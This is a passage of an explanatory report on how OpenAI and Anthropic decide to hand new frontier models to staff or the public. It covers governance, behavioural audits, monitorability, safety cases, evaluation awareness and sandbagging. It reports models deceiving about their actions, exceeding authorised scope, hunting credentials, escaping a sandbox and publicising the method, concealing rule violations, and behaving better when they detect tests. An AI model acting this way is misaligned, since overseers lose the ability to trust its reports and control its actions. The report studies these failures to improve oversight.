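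| Capability threshold | High in cyber: misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. Critical: safeguards during development | Double the rate of AI progress: outside review if the public Risk Report is heavily redacted |
| New tools or uses | Review if the change is significant and existing reports no longer fit | Large-scale, fully autonomous research brings an internal model into the next Risk Report |
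| Public release | Tests and, at High or above, sufficient safeguards first | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |

Companies' survey answers suggest that testing before internal use was far from universal in 2025. For *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests were complete before a model's broad internal deployment. One answered "partial", and said outsiders had finished all their tests for scheming, cyberattack and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) beforehand. Another said the outside tests were completed afterwards. The institute also asked what level of safety testing companies required for broad internal deployment, and the choices included no formal requirements.

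The companies gave these answers about themselves, and "broad" is vague enough that a company could truthfully answer "before" even if several hundred engineers had already used the model for weeks. The answer "after" is more informative, because a company has little reason to make itself look worse.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a decision starts with automated tests. OpenAI sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can recommend deeper work, such as testing by human experts or outside organisations, if the evidence is unclear. OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent it, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.

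The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different conditions. For an internal handover, those conditions might be fewer permissions or fewer users. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which is reasonable but favours conditions over refusal.

The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or somebody the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept the remaining risk, reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without the group. It also appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. The group gives advice rather than a sign-off, because it has no power to refuse.

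The board of directors can overrule them by reversing a decision or ordering a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. This power is effective for a public release that takes weeks to prepare, but less so for an internal handover, because employees may have used the model for days before the committee looks at it. Reversing the decision would end their access but would not undo anything the model had already done.

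OpenAI also commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. An executive who overrules the group therefore runs some risk that colleagues will find out.

It is less clear how these roles apply to the stages OpenAI described in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. The two texts are compatible if many changes of stage fall outside the framework and go to somebody else. But "may" could also mean that the group now sees only the cases that others choose to send it. The sentence doesn't tell a research team whether its next checkpoint needs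 the group's attention. Raj's account of the newer rule for research jobs is similarly unclear, because it mentions an approved safety case but doesn't identify who approves it.

### Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. They must promptly share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after it is made.

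The exception concerns arguments about what Anthropic calls marginal risk, in which a company says its model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The extra approval makes sense because every company in a race can make this argument and be right about its own small contribution while the total risk keeps growing.

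OpenAI's rule for a similar situation relies more on public disclosure. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, but it must publicly acknowledge doing so, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The rule does not require board approval.

Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. To address conflicts of interest, Version 3.0 lets staff report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and requires that complaints about the officer can also reach a board member. It does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree about a model.

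The policy rarely requires approvers to refuse. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases: if the company has a clear lead but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Otherwise, the decision is a matter of judgement. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

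The Trust has gained influence since February. From version 3.2, it can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Version 3.0 also required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on the draft, but by version 3.4 the policy instead required Anthropic to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". Anthropic may still use separate reviewers, but that step of the policy no longer requires it to.

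None of these bodies appears in Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview handover, in which research leadership reviewed the testers' recommendation. Review by research leaders is quick and well informed, but they are presumably responsible for the people who built the model, and they are among those who gain most from using it soon.

### Why the builder should not approve

The team that trained a model knows which tasks went wrong during training, which tests are unreliable and where to look for trouble. An outsider with a day to review the model could easily miss something that the training team would spot in an hour, which is a good reason for the team to supply evidence and answer questions.

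The team that trained the model is badly placed to decide whether to hand it over. Most evidence about a new model is ambiguous. A strange log entry might be a sign of deception or a bug in the test, and a team that has worked on the model for months and has a deadline coming up has a strong incentive to believe it's a bug, even if everyone is honest. The team is also directly affected by a delay, but may not be affected by an accident.

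A separate approver adds little if it only reads the builder's report. Suppose the training team's tests miss half of all serious faults, and a second team's tests would also miss half. If the two teams test separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the share of faults that both miss is:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

If the second team runs no tests of its own, it can catch a mistake in the first team's reasoning but not a fault that never showed up in the test results, so the share may stay close to 50%. In practice, two teams at the same company would probably use similar methods and miss some of the same faults, so the share would fall somewhere in between.

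This separation is well established in drug manufacturing. US regulations require a manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject its products. The unit must review each batch's production records before the company releases the batch, and the company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy. The unit is independent of production, so a production manager whose batch is late cannot release it. However, the unit is not independent of the company, since it consists of employees or a contractor working for the manufacturer.

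OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the expertise of such a quality unit but not its power to reject. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer, because the company's policy gives the officer a part in the final decision. At both companies, the chief executive is ultimately responsible both for shipping products and for deciding whether they are safe enough.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with chief executives. A drug batch has to meet a written specification, so the quality unit can reject it without weighing the drug's benefits. Nobody has a comparable specification for a new AI model, so an approver has to weigh uncertain dangers against the harm from waiting, including harm to safety research. A committee that is blamed for accidents but not for delays might refuse too often, while chief executives are at least answerable for both.

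A company could get most of the benefit by letting its reviewers impose a hold that only the chief executive can lift, in writing and with a copy to the board. The reviewers could not block a model forever, but nobody could overrule them without the board being told. It would also help if the board, rather than the executives under review, appointed and removed the reviewers. A full committee would be too slow for small daily changes, so the company could let a single reviewer from outside the training team approve these within limits set in advance.

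### The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI called off a release at a late stage. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it was holding back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

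The reported fault, exceeding instructions, matters indirectly under the *Preparedness Framework*, because it is not one of the three abilities the framework tracks. To show that a High or Critical model will not cause severe harm on its own, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it if it didn't, or that its permissions are too limited for it to do much damage. Tests in which the model exceeds its authority undermine the first argument, so the company has to rely on the other two, which may be harder for a public product than for a tool used by its own staff.

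Reviewers who looked only at capability scores might therefore have approved the model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as capable as the Astra model already on the market, it would not have crossed a new threshold, and only its behaviour would have given reviewers a reason to stop it.

It is not clear who made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, it would have been the chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI mentioned the case only briefly in November and did not say whether the group recommended the hold or whether anyone argued against it. The case is evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release for safety reasons, at least when it is already under heavy scrutiny after an accident, but it provides little evidence about whether the company's reviewers could have forced the same result against the wishes of its leaders.

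The hold also came at the last of OpenAI's three stages. Tests inside the company had shown that the model sometimes exceeded its authority. The decision whether employees could keep using it for practical work after October is separate, and it matters more for the risks of internal use. A hold on release does not restrict an agent that already has access to the company's code unless somebody also withdraws that access.

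## What is tested before approval, and what the results can show

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two faults. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Capability scores would not reveal either fault, so reviewers need several kinds of evidence and may have little time to collect it.

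### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic has described its February 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview in enough detail to follow step by step. The review began with the first deployable version, before staff could use the model in agentic tools, because Anthropic worried that a misaligned model might act against the company from inside its systems.

The team ran its dozen or so assessments in parallel. They included:

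- An automated behavioural audit, in which another AI model puts the new one into invented situations and looks for bad conduct.
- The same kind of audit with the model's internal activity adjusted to suppress evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested.
- Tests of how well the model could evade safeguards.
- Checks for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, on tests of dangerous abilities.
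- Measurements of how much the model could work out without writing any reasoning down.
- A replay of a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents, with monitors examining the results afterwards.
- A look at the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning.
- Attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

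The team found no sign of a coherent misaligned goal, meaning an unwanted aim the model pursues consistently, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it.

Other findings showed abilities and behaviour that make a model harder to supervise. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without showing it. It sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it had identified as wrong. Anthropic thought that people could still detect these false claims in transcripts.

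Anthropic calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check". In its account, the company doesn't specify a score that would have blocked the model or list any exceptions, so the outcome seems to have depended on judgement. A few rules written beforehand would have made the decision easier to defend. For example, the company could have decided that any serious attempt to steal weights would keep the model from everyone except the people investigating it.

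### What came to light afterwards

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. Some versions searched for credentials that the company had chosen not to give them, or got round limits on their permissions. One posted a user's code-related material on a public page against the user's wishes. Another was told to stop one evaluation and also shut down similar ones that other people were running.

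In another case, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, and then, without being asked, published details of its method on several obscure public websites. It did not gain access to its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems. In a few rare cases, a model broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were recklessly trying to finish their tasks and had no separate hidden goal.

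Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them, and it mostly blames the test conditions. The auditing model cannot easily simulate a very long working session, and the worst behaviour is rare, so testers would have needed many long transcripts to find it. A small group also cannot supply the variety of tasks that a whole company does, and the short window encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Next time, Anthropic wants to rehearse the tests on an earlier checkpoint so that the team does not spend the window fixing the tests.

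With two weeks instead of a day to test the model, the same small group could produce many more transcripts, but it still could not reproduce the work of the whole company. Anthropic is therefore also building more tests that run inside the tools its engineers use.

Every test that isolated the model's inclinations suggested that all versions of Mythos Preview were safer than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. But a model with better inclinations can still cause more harm overall. Anthropic compares this to a skilled mountain guide, whose greater caution may not make up for leading more dangerous climbs. Suppose an old model causes trouble in 2 of every 100,000 tasks and a new one in only 1. If staff give the new model four times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles. If the new model is also better at hacking, each incident may do more damage. Reviewers will miss this added risk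 if they only check whether a checkpoint behaves better than the last one.

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic also argued that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in the model. That argument applies to the full assessment, which continued throughout post-training. A single day of testing seems long enough to catch a model that readily tries to steal its own weights, but too short to catch one that is only occasionally reckless.

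### Behavioural audits

The later, full version of the automated audit had 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, mostly written by people. In each session, an investigator model tried to provoke the model under test. It could write the system prompt, play the user, invent the results of tool calls, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scored the behaviour on several dozen measures, such as willingness to deceive a user.

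Anthropic had recently made the audit more realistic. Some sessions used real tools on isolated computers, used copies of the company's own code, or continued real sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The company acknowledges that this last method is biased, because a new model that misbehaved just as much but in different situations would look better than it was.

The choice of investigator can also affect what an audit finds. Anthropic ran the audit once with a version of Opus 4.6 that had fewer guardrails and once with Mythos Preview investigating itself. Mythos Preview was much better at provoking worrying behaviour. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself, and the overall comparison between models was the same both times. This is encouraging, although two investigators from the same company could still miss the same problems.

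Computers can run thousands of sessions at once, so an audit fits easily into a day, but reading the results takes longer. For the full assessment, people inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts, as part of work that took experts many hundreds of hours. Finishing even 500 hours of work in one day would take about 21 people working round the clock. In a short review, other models therefore do most of the reading, and experts see only what those models select.

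### Dangerous-capability tests

An audit examines what a model tends to do, while a capability test measures what it could do if it or its user tried. Capability tests can simplify a review considerably, because whether a model would try to break into a computer network matters much less if it is unable to do so.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how the company turns test scores into judgements. It concluded that Opus 4.6 could carry out long software tasks to a high standard but was far from able to automate research fully. The model had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, but Anthropic judged that it could not help a well-resourced group make a novel weapon. The company rated the risk of novel weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty". No test measures that risk directly. Testers can measure how well a model answers questions or completes parts of a task, but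 experts must then estimate how much this would help a real group.

Automated question sets and hacking exercises can produce a first result within hours. A trial with human participants, such as the virology trial with Mythos Preview, takes far longer because the company has to recruit people, give them time to work and grade what they produce. A sensible handover rule would let a small group start using the model after the automated tests but keep the helpful-only version restricted until the human trial results are in. It would also treat low scores with caution, since the model might be sandbagging or the testers might not have found the best way to use it.

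### Can monitors follow the model's reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies use other models to read it. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour, and tests it during training and again before deployment.

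To test whether a model could evade monitoring, testers can give it a secret second task and see whether it completes the task without a monitor raising the alarm. They can also set problems that the model has to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. A model that does well on these can do more of its thinking in a single pass through the network, which leaves no text for a monitor to read. Both tests are quick, and Anthropic fitted versions of them into its 24-hour review window.

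Good results on these tests do not mean that the written reasoning is complete. In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work. The model wrote nothing about this, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed it. In one episode, the model was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

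Training can damage monitorability. If an automated grader penalises bad intentions in the model's reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing them down without changing its behaviour, so reviewers need the training history as well as the test scores. Anthropic discloses an incident that could have affected how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their reasoning text, which makes good scores for those models harder to interpret.

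### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, and look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception or danger. When early versions of Mythos Preview hid rule violations, Anthropic's researchers found activity they associate with concealment and strategic manipulation, even where the model's text was ambiguous. They concluded that the model knew its actions were deceptive.

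Researchers can also change the model's internal activity and observe the effect. The team used this method to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated in a second run of its audit. This run is a useful check because, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, internal evidence suggested that the final model privately considered whether it was in a test.

Once the tools exist, researchers can apply them to a new checkpoint within a day, but working out what an unexpected pattern means may take much longer. The label "concealment" is the researchers' own interpretation, and they may never have identified the pattern that matters most. In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic described some of its interpretability work as "exploratory", which still seems a fair description of the field. An alarming pattern is a good reason to delay a handover, but failing to find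 one is much weaker evidence in the model's favour.

### Tests of the safeguards

Because no test of the model is conclusive, reviewers also need to know whether the surrounding safeguards work. The most direct method is to replay situations in which the model misbehaved. OpenAI did this with a small set of them, using new monitoring, before it restored its long-running internal model. The monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to log in to computing resources belonging to other employees. The attempt failed, but some companies might have rated it as more severe.

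A replay of this kind takes hours at most, but it tests the monitors only against known failures. To look for unknown ones, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Anthropic tests its filters against weapons misuse partly through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Such searches need weeks or months, since finding nothing on the first day may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack yet.

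A company can do much of this work before the new checkpoint is ready by testing its sandbox and monitors with older models for months. It can then use the review period to test whatever safeguards the new model might be able to defeat. It must also check the installation that the next recipient will use, as Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms showed.

### How much a clean test rules out

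Suppose that testers run a model on *n* tasks and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean result is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, so:

n × p ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

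p ≈ 3/n

If testers find no failures in 10,000 samples, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, testers would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. A rate of 0.03% would mean about 300 failures in a million uses, but the same clean result is also consistent with none.

| Clean samples | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
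|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 2,300 | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The second row has 2,300 samples, the same as the number of sessions in Anthropic's full audit. If a model would do something reckless in 1 of every 10,000 such sessions, there is about a 79% chance that 2,300 sessions would contain no example. Anthropic's monitors found clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Even 10,000 samples would have only about a 1% chance of including an event that happens once in a million.

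These limits depend on two assumptions that are rarely quite true. The first is that the samples are independent, but testers often run the same scenario several times. With 2,300 sessions and 1,150 scenarios, each scenario is run twice on average. If both runs always came out the same way, there would effectively be only 1,150 samples, and the limit would double to 0.26%. In a more extreme case, 10,000 runs of 100 scenarios could amount to only 100 samples, with a limit of 3%.

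The tasks also have to represent the work that the model will do after the handover. If the test includes no day-long sessions, it puts no statistical limit on their failure rate. If such sessions make up 1% of real use, the overall failure rate could in principle be slightly above 1%, even if the other 99% of use has a failure rate of no more than 0.03%. Replaying real staff requests helps, but people made those requests to an older model, and they will probably give a better one harder jobs and more freedom.

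The calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. If the judge model catches only half of them, the limit after 10,000 apparently clean samples is 0.06%. If testers find one failure in *n* samples, the limit is about 4.7/*n*. A clean result on the same test after fixing that case is not new evidence about other cases, so the company needs new tasks to show that a retrained checkpoint is better in general.

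However, an audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour may test the model much harder than ordinary work does. If so, a clean result is more reassuring than the formula suggests, though nobody can say by how much. Training records also help because they are large enough to show rare behaviour. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. At that rate, 300,000 transcripts would contain about 150 attempts, while 2,300 would contain about one. A reviewer with only a day should read the summaries of the training record first.

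Anthropic had seen some of these warning signs before the handover, but could not tell whether the model would behave the same way in real use. More samples would have given a better estimate of how often the signs appeared in training, but would not have resolved this uncertainty.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Testers cannot realistically run three million day-long sessions before every handover. To argue that a serious accident is very unlikely, a company has to combine what it knows about the model with evidence about its safeguards. Other industries with dangerous technology do this with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case covers how a system is used in a given context. Evidence that a model is safe in a sandbox may therefore be no use to an engineer who wants to connect it to the company's code.

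OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, divide the technical argument into alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* and thezvi's post summarize the guidelines.

For alignment, the company has to show that training did not reward bad behaviour. People and AI agents should check the training tasks for flaws a model could exploit, and graders should penalise attempts to cheat. The evidence includes reviews of earlier runs, tests against past failures and stress tests under the worst conditions the team can devise. OpenAI also recommends measuring evaluation awareness and blocking the run if it reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model has less incentive to disguise it.

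Containment requires evidence that the model cannot get out even if it tries. The company should repeatedly attack its own sandboxes, the infrastructure that hosts them, and every service the model could touch during training, including stored copies of web pages. For monitoring, OpenAI wants live systems that miss very few bad actions, alert a person on call, and can pause the run automatically. It also wants transcripts kept in storage that nobody can edit, which would address some of the problems METR found in the Hugging Face incident, where agents faked parts of their command records.

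Staff should also write down dissenting views and imagine in advance how the run could go wrong, and the case should state what risk remains. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the case, each with the power to veto the run. The company should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as producing data or grading other models. At a handover, that record would help reviewers see which earlier models had shaped the new one.

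The benefit of combining the three parts is easy to calculate if they are independent. Suppose that a model attempts something harmful 300 times in a million uses, the limit from 10,000 clean samples. If the sandbox stops 90% of these attempts and monitors stop 90% of the rest, the number that succeed is:

300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3

But the same hacking skill could defeat both the sandbox and the monitors. If every attempt that gets past the sandbox also gets past the monitors, 30 succeed instead of 3. A safety case that multiplies such figures therefore needs evidence that the safeguards do not fail together, which testing each one separately cannot provide.

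Anthropic's February *Risk Report* has a similar structure. Anthropic made four main claims to argue that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company: experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, the alignment assessment found none, the model was not capable enough to have fooled that assessment, and it could do only limited hidden reasoning. The company also cited evidence about its monitoring and security, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

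Setting out the argument this way lets critics see where it might fail. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, goes through the August version claim by claim. The first claim in that version is that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the evidence for it comes from evaluations, but a sufficiently covert model would presumably hide its abilities during them.

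thezvi also disputed the idea that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In the company's own evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents of hacking real websites followed. Anthropic did not notice until it carried out a large review in response to events at OpenAI. This is a strong objection, because the failure occurred in the kind of monitoring on which the rest of the argument relies. Anthropic did raise its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", but The Next Web reported that it did so because of uncertainty, not new evidence, and that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

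A safety case can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points out that misalignment could spread while a company is using a model, especially if agents have lasting memory or share information across much of the company. For instance, an agent might read another agent's notes and adopt its aims. Tests that start every session with a blank memory would not reveal this spread. Apart from Anthropic's report on Mythos, Redwood found no company report that explicitly discussed this risk for a particular deployment.

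thezvi thought that full use of OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement, but doubted that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. OpenAI itself calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft engineer can often rely on well-understood physics to predict how a part will fail. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a new model will behave, so much of their evidence comes from the tests and monitoring whose limits are described above.

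The biggest gap for handovers is that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning runs, not to internal or external deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers use safety cases for both development and deployment decisions. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved to internal deployment and had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. However, a safety case for a training run would not be enough for that review.

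Suppose OpenAI has an approved case for training a model in a sandbox without internet access, and 500 engineers then want to use the model with Slack and the company's code. Most of the containment evidence no longer applies, because the engineers need the model to reach systems that the sandbox blocked. The monitoring evidence comes from training tasks, which may be quite different from the engineers' daily work. Some of the alignment evidence still applies if the engineers receive the same checkpoint. The reviewers would need new tests with the engineers' own tools and permissions, and a new argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable.

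## Why a passed review can mislead

The limit of about 3/*n* on a model's failure rate after *n* tests without a failure holds only if the model behaves the same way in the tests as it will in use. But the model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, or do badly on purpose. Its developers may have retrained it until it passed, or tested an earlier version. Some tests also measure the wrong thing, so even a perfect score is little evidence that a handover is safe.

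### Evaluation awareness

Most tests are artificial, and a capable model can often tell. The data may look made up, tool results may contradict each other, or an obstacle may seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that models may easily recognize a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous generation.

Ordinary training can strengthen this tendency. OpenAI found that a model reasoned more about how its work would be graded and overseen over the course of training that focused on capabilities. A model can therefore start reasoning about graders without being trained on mock safety tests.

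If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results can look much too good. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it believes it is in a test, and otherwise misbehaves in 1% of sessions. It recognises 80% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real work for a test. The failure rates are then:

Tests: 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%

Real work: 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%

The tests underestimate the problem by a factor of 4.5, and running more of them would make the company more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

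In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that it recognised a test about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent, and saw no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone.

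OpenAI and Apollo Research found stronger evidence that awareness of being tested can cause a model to behave better. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that greater awareness of being tested might account for some of the drop. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they added such thoughts.

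Models have since become better at telling tests from real use. For Anthropic's 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.8, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to distinguish tests from real deployment data. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Without being asked, Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested in 26.3% of runs of a sabotage test, but in only 1.2% of runs of another test in which it continued existing work. Because the rate varied so widely with the type of test, a single figure for a model's "awareness" is not very informative.

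When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being tested, the model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, and it deceived people and left out important information more often. However, suppressing a pattern that should have been meaningless reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly as much as suppressing the test representations did, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand the company's monitoring better, than researchers believe.

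A model's awareness of being tested doesn't always make it look safer, so reviewers can't simply add a margin to the measured failure rate. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety*. They ran six models on a test of whether an agent respects warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised Codex logs. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

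The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success depended more on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, but 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings and 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads). The lower rate makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a good reason to ignore it.

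The study covers only six models, and Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that their test cases only approximately matched real ones. Attempts in which the model guessed right may also have differed in other ways from those in which it guessed wrong. Still, the study is good evidence that reviewers cannot correct for awareness with a fixed margin. OpenAI notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A test like this may therefore help reviewers decide whether a new checkpoint is worse than the last one, even if they can't use it to estimate how often either will fail.

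The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent deployed inside an AI company, which is very close to the situation after an internal handover. The tool extends Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework for alignment tests. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sessions from the two, it judged the one from AISI's tool to be less like a test 74% of the time. This is an improvement, but the judgement is relative, and the model may still have recognised both as tests.

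OpenAI also removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them from the same point. When the work involves tools, a second language model simulates their responses using a copy of the code and records of the original session. OpenAI says that tests written for a particular fault tend to cover situations where the fault has already occurred, while real conversations cover a wider range. But if the simulated tools respond inconsistently, the new model may notice.

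Outside evaluators usually have no such conversations. OpenAI tested whether public conversations could replace them, using about 100,000 from a collection called WildChat. It had five of its models write new final replies, graded the replies for 19 categories of bad behaviour, and compared the rates with its estimates from real use. Older public conversations may not reveal newer faults because people now use AI differently. They are probably an even poorer substitute for the work of a company's own engineers, who give agents long tasks and wide permissions.

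Containing a model during tests can also make them less realistic. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the tests that gave models internet access. This was sensible, since some tests run with safeguards switched off. But a model that expects internet access and doesn't find it has another clue that it is being tested. Reviewers may have to accept that models may recognise some early tests, and get more realistic evidence from a small, closely monitored pilot.

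### Sandbagging

Evaluation awareness also makes sandbagging possible, since a model has to recognise a test of its abilities before it can deliberately do badly on it. This is a serious problem at a handover because reviewers often use low scores to justify light safeguards. If a model seems unable to break into a network, for example, reviewers may let it run on a less secure one.

According to Kumari, Anthropic's report says a model could underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it has a misaligned wish to get deployed or to face less monitoring. A person could also instruct a model to underperform. The score is too low in every case, but what the company should do next depends heavily on the reason.

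A model may get the same low score whether it is sandbagging or the test is poorly designed. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could strategically choose how often to take harmful actions, but was less confident in the result because it decided it had not drawn out the model's full ability. In another test, which gave the model a harmful side task, Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor in two of the conditions. Anthropic thought the lower scores were real, partly because the model scored highly elsewhere. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi was suspicious of these scores and complained that Anthropic did not explain its confidence.

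Anthropic also looked for sandbagging directly. It had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots of Opus 4.6, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only version. Including the early snapshots was a good idea, because a model that learned to sandbag during training might have been clumsier about it at first.

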